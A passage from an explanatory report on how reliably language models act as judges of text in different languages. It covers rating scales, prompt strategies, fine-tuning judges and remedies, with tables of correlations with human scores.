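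The effect of changing the scale also varied with the language of the instructions. On an instruction-following benchmark, switching from a 0–5 scale to 0–10 moved 20% of the scores by more than 10 points with English instructions and 28% with Korean ones. A new scale could therefore change the difference between languages as well as the scores. The study covered only English, Korean, Chinese and Japanese, so the effect of changing the scale in a low-resource language is unknown. A simple scale such as 1 to 5, with a clear description of each score, is a sensible starting point.

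### Changing the prompt

Mehrabi and colleagues ran the widest test of prompts in low-resource languages, comparing nine prompting strategies. The strategy alone explained only 1.2% of the variation in scores. The combination of judge and strategy explained a further 5.6%, because the same prompt often affected judges differently.

The largest contrast came from writing the instructions and rubric in the language of the answer, which raised Gemma 3's average score but lowered Aya Expanse's. Aya's average drop was modest, but its scores fell much more in some languages, by 2.16 points in Yoruba, 1.56 in Hausa and 1.20 in Swahili. They hardly changed in Ewe or Kinyarwanda.

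These changes don't show which scores were right. Gemma's scores with the simplest prompt were unusually low, so part of the increase may have corrected a problem unrelated to language. Native speakers checked the translated prompts in only some of the languages, so poor translations may have caused some of Aya's losses.

The researchers also compared the judges' scores with human scores on three datasets. The table gives the correlations for machine translations into 11 African languages, followed by the average over all three datasets.

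| Prompt | Aya Expanse 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B | Average, three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge takes the role of an expert | 0.404 | 0.423 | 0.415 | 0.366 | 0.483 |
| English instructions that name the language | 0.326 | 0.406 | 0.398 | 0.335 | 0.422 |
| Instructions in the language of the answer | 0.219 | 0.455 | 0.414 | 0.356 | 0.366 |
| Translate into English first | 0.244 | 0.331 | 0.266 | 0.250 | 0.321 |

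The role prompt described the judge as a professional translator and evaluator who specialised in the language pair. Role prompting had the highest average across the three datasets, but two of them contain only English texts. On the African translations alone, it averaged 0.40 and translating first averaged 0.27. Gemma did best there with instructions in the language of the answer, at 0.455, which barely meets Arawjo's minimum for using a judge.

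The poor result for translating before grading comes from a narrow version of the idea, in which a single prompt instructed the judge to translate the text "mentally", write down what it understood and then grade that. A judge that can't read Yoruba won't translate it well. A separate translation system might do better, but it could also obscure the mistakes the judge is supposed to detect.

On summaries, scores were slightly more consistent across languages when the prompt asked the judge to reason step by step. The standard deviation of the language averages was 2.1% of their mean, compared with 3.1% for the simplest prompt. Step-by-step reasoning seemed to give the most consistent scores overall, but the researchers didn't use it for translation, where scores differed most between languages.

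For judges with extra training in grading, the evidence favours English rubrics. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) trained judges to grade Spanish and Basque answers. One version of the training material was fully translated, while the other kept the rubrics and reference answers in English. When tested with English rubrics, judges trained on the fully translated material had a correlation of 0.56 with the correct scores, compared with 0.73 for judges trained with English rubrics.

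None of these prompt tests measured the score gap between good and bad answers in each language. Trying two or three prompts on the damaged pairs described in the section on testing would measure it with little extra work. English instructions with an expert role are a reasonable first choice, and instructions in the language of the answer are the alternative.

### Training or replacing the judge

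Training can reduce errors, but it needs many graded examples. Zubiaga and colleagues machine-translated 100,000 graded answers from English into Spanish and Basque and used them to train three models with 8 billion parameters, one of them already adapted to Basque. The table gives the average correlation with the correct scores on 500 test items.

| Language of the training data | English test | Spanish test | Basque test |
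|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.602 | 0.468 | 0.567 |
| English only | 0.840 | 0.663 | 0.636 |
| Basque only | 0.755 | 0.757 | 0.724 |
| All three | 0.793 | 0.785 | 0.766 |

Training the judges only on English improved them in every language, but it also widened the difference between English and Basque from about 0.04 to 0.20. With training data in all three languages, the difference was 0.03. Training a judge only on English may therefore make its results less comparable across languages.

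Adapting the model to Basque helped about as much as training it as a judge. The adapted model had a correlation of 0.745 on the Basque test with no training as a judge, and 0.805 after such training in all three languages.

These figures are probably optimistic, because GPT-4o wrote the test answers to match particular scores, by the same procedure used for the training data. On a different benchmark with human scores, the training made larger models worse. It improved the small ones, but they still did worse than large models without it. A developer with no graded examples of the kind of text to be scored should therefore try a larger general model first.

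The ready-made multilingual judge M-Prometheus doesn't remove language differences either. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the 14-billion-parameter version gave rejected responses an average score of 3.18 in Hindi and 2.50 in Italian. That 0.68-point range was wider than the 0.5 to 0.6 points for the three general-purpose judges. Its pairwise accuracy on Safety was 78% in English but 67% in Hebrew, even with ties counted as correct. None of the 23 languages is low-resource, so the data don't show how it would do in Amharic.

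Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, can also score inconsistently across languages. In the same study, Qwen3-32B ran in reasoning mode, and its average scores for rejected Safety responses varied more between languages than those of any judge in the main test. The researchers didn't run Qwen3-32B without reasoning, so the comparison can't show whether reasoning reduced or increased the variation.

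The strongest current models are more promising, because GPT-6.1's verdicts rarely differed from its English ones in the test by Liu, Fan and Fu. If the current judge misreads the texts, a stronger one is probably the best remedy to try, although it costs more per answer and may still compress scores on a scale.

### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on what the damaged pairs and the repeated scores reveal.

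| Test result | What to try first | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scores higher or lower than in English, with the same gap | Subtract an offset, or set a threshold for the language | The offset may not fit new kinds of text |
| Smaller gap, but the order is nearly always right | Use the scores as they are for ranking, and stretch them for averages across languages | Stretching magnifies errors in single scores |
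| Many ties, but few reversals | Compare the answers in pairs, or use soft scores | Soft scores fail with some judges |
| Reversals that change from run to run | Average several runs | Errors that recur in every run remain |
| The same reversals in every run | Try a stronger judge, then other prompts | A new judge needs the whole test again |

If no available judge reliably scores the intact text above a seriously damaged copy, human raters should replace the judge. Human raters should also make the final decision when one wrong score could do serious harm, for example when a safety filter handles a language in which the judge often misreads texts. If nobody can find speakers of the language even for a small test, there is no sound basis for trusting or correcting the judge's scores.

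To estimate a model's average quality, native speakers can score a random sample of its outputs. The tester can then subtract the judge's scores from theirs on that sample and add the average difference to the judge's overall average. This corrects the average without assuming anything about shift or compression.

How much the judge adds depends on its correlation with the human scores. If the judge has scored far more texts than people have, and the tester gives its scores the best possible weight, combining them with n human scores is worth about n / (1 − correlation²) human scores alone. With a correlation of 0.63, which meets Arawjo's recommended level, 100 human scores become worth about 166. With the Bashkir judges' correlation of 0.46 for grammar, they become worth 127. With the correlation of 0.16 for language correctness, they become worth only 103, so the judge saves almost no human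 work.
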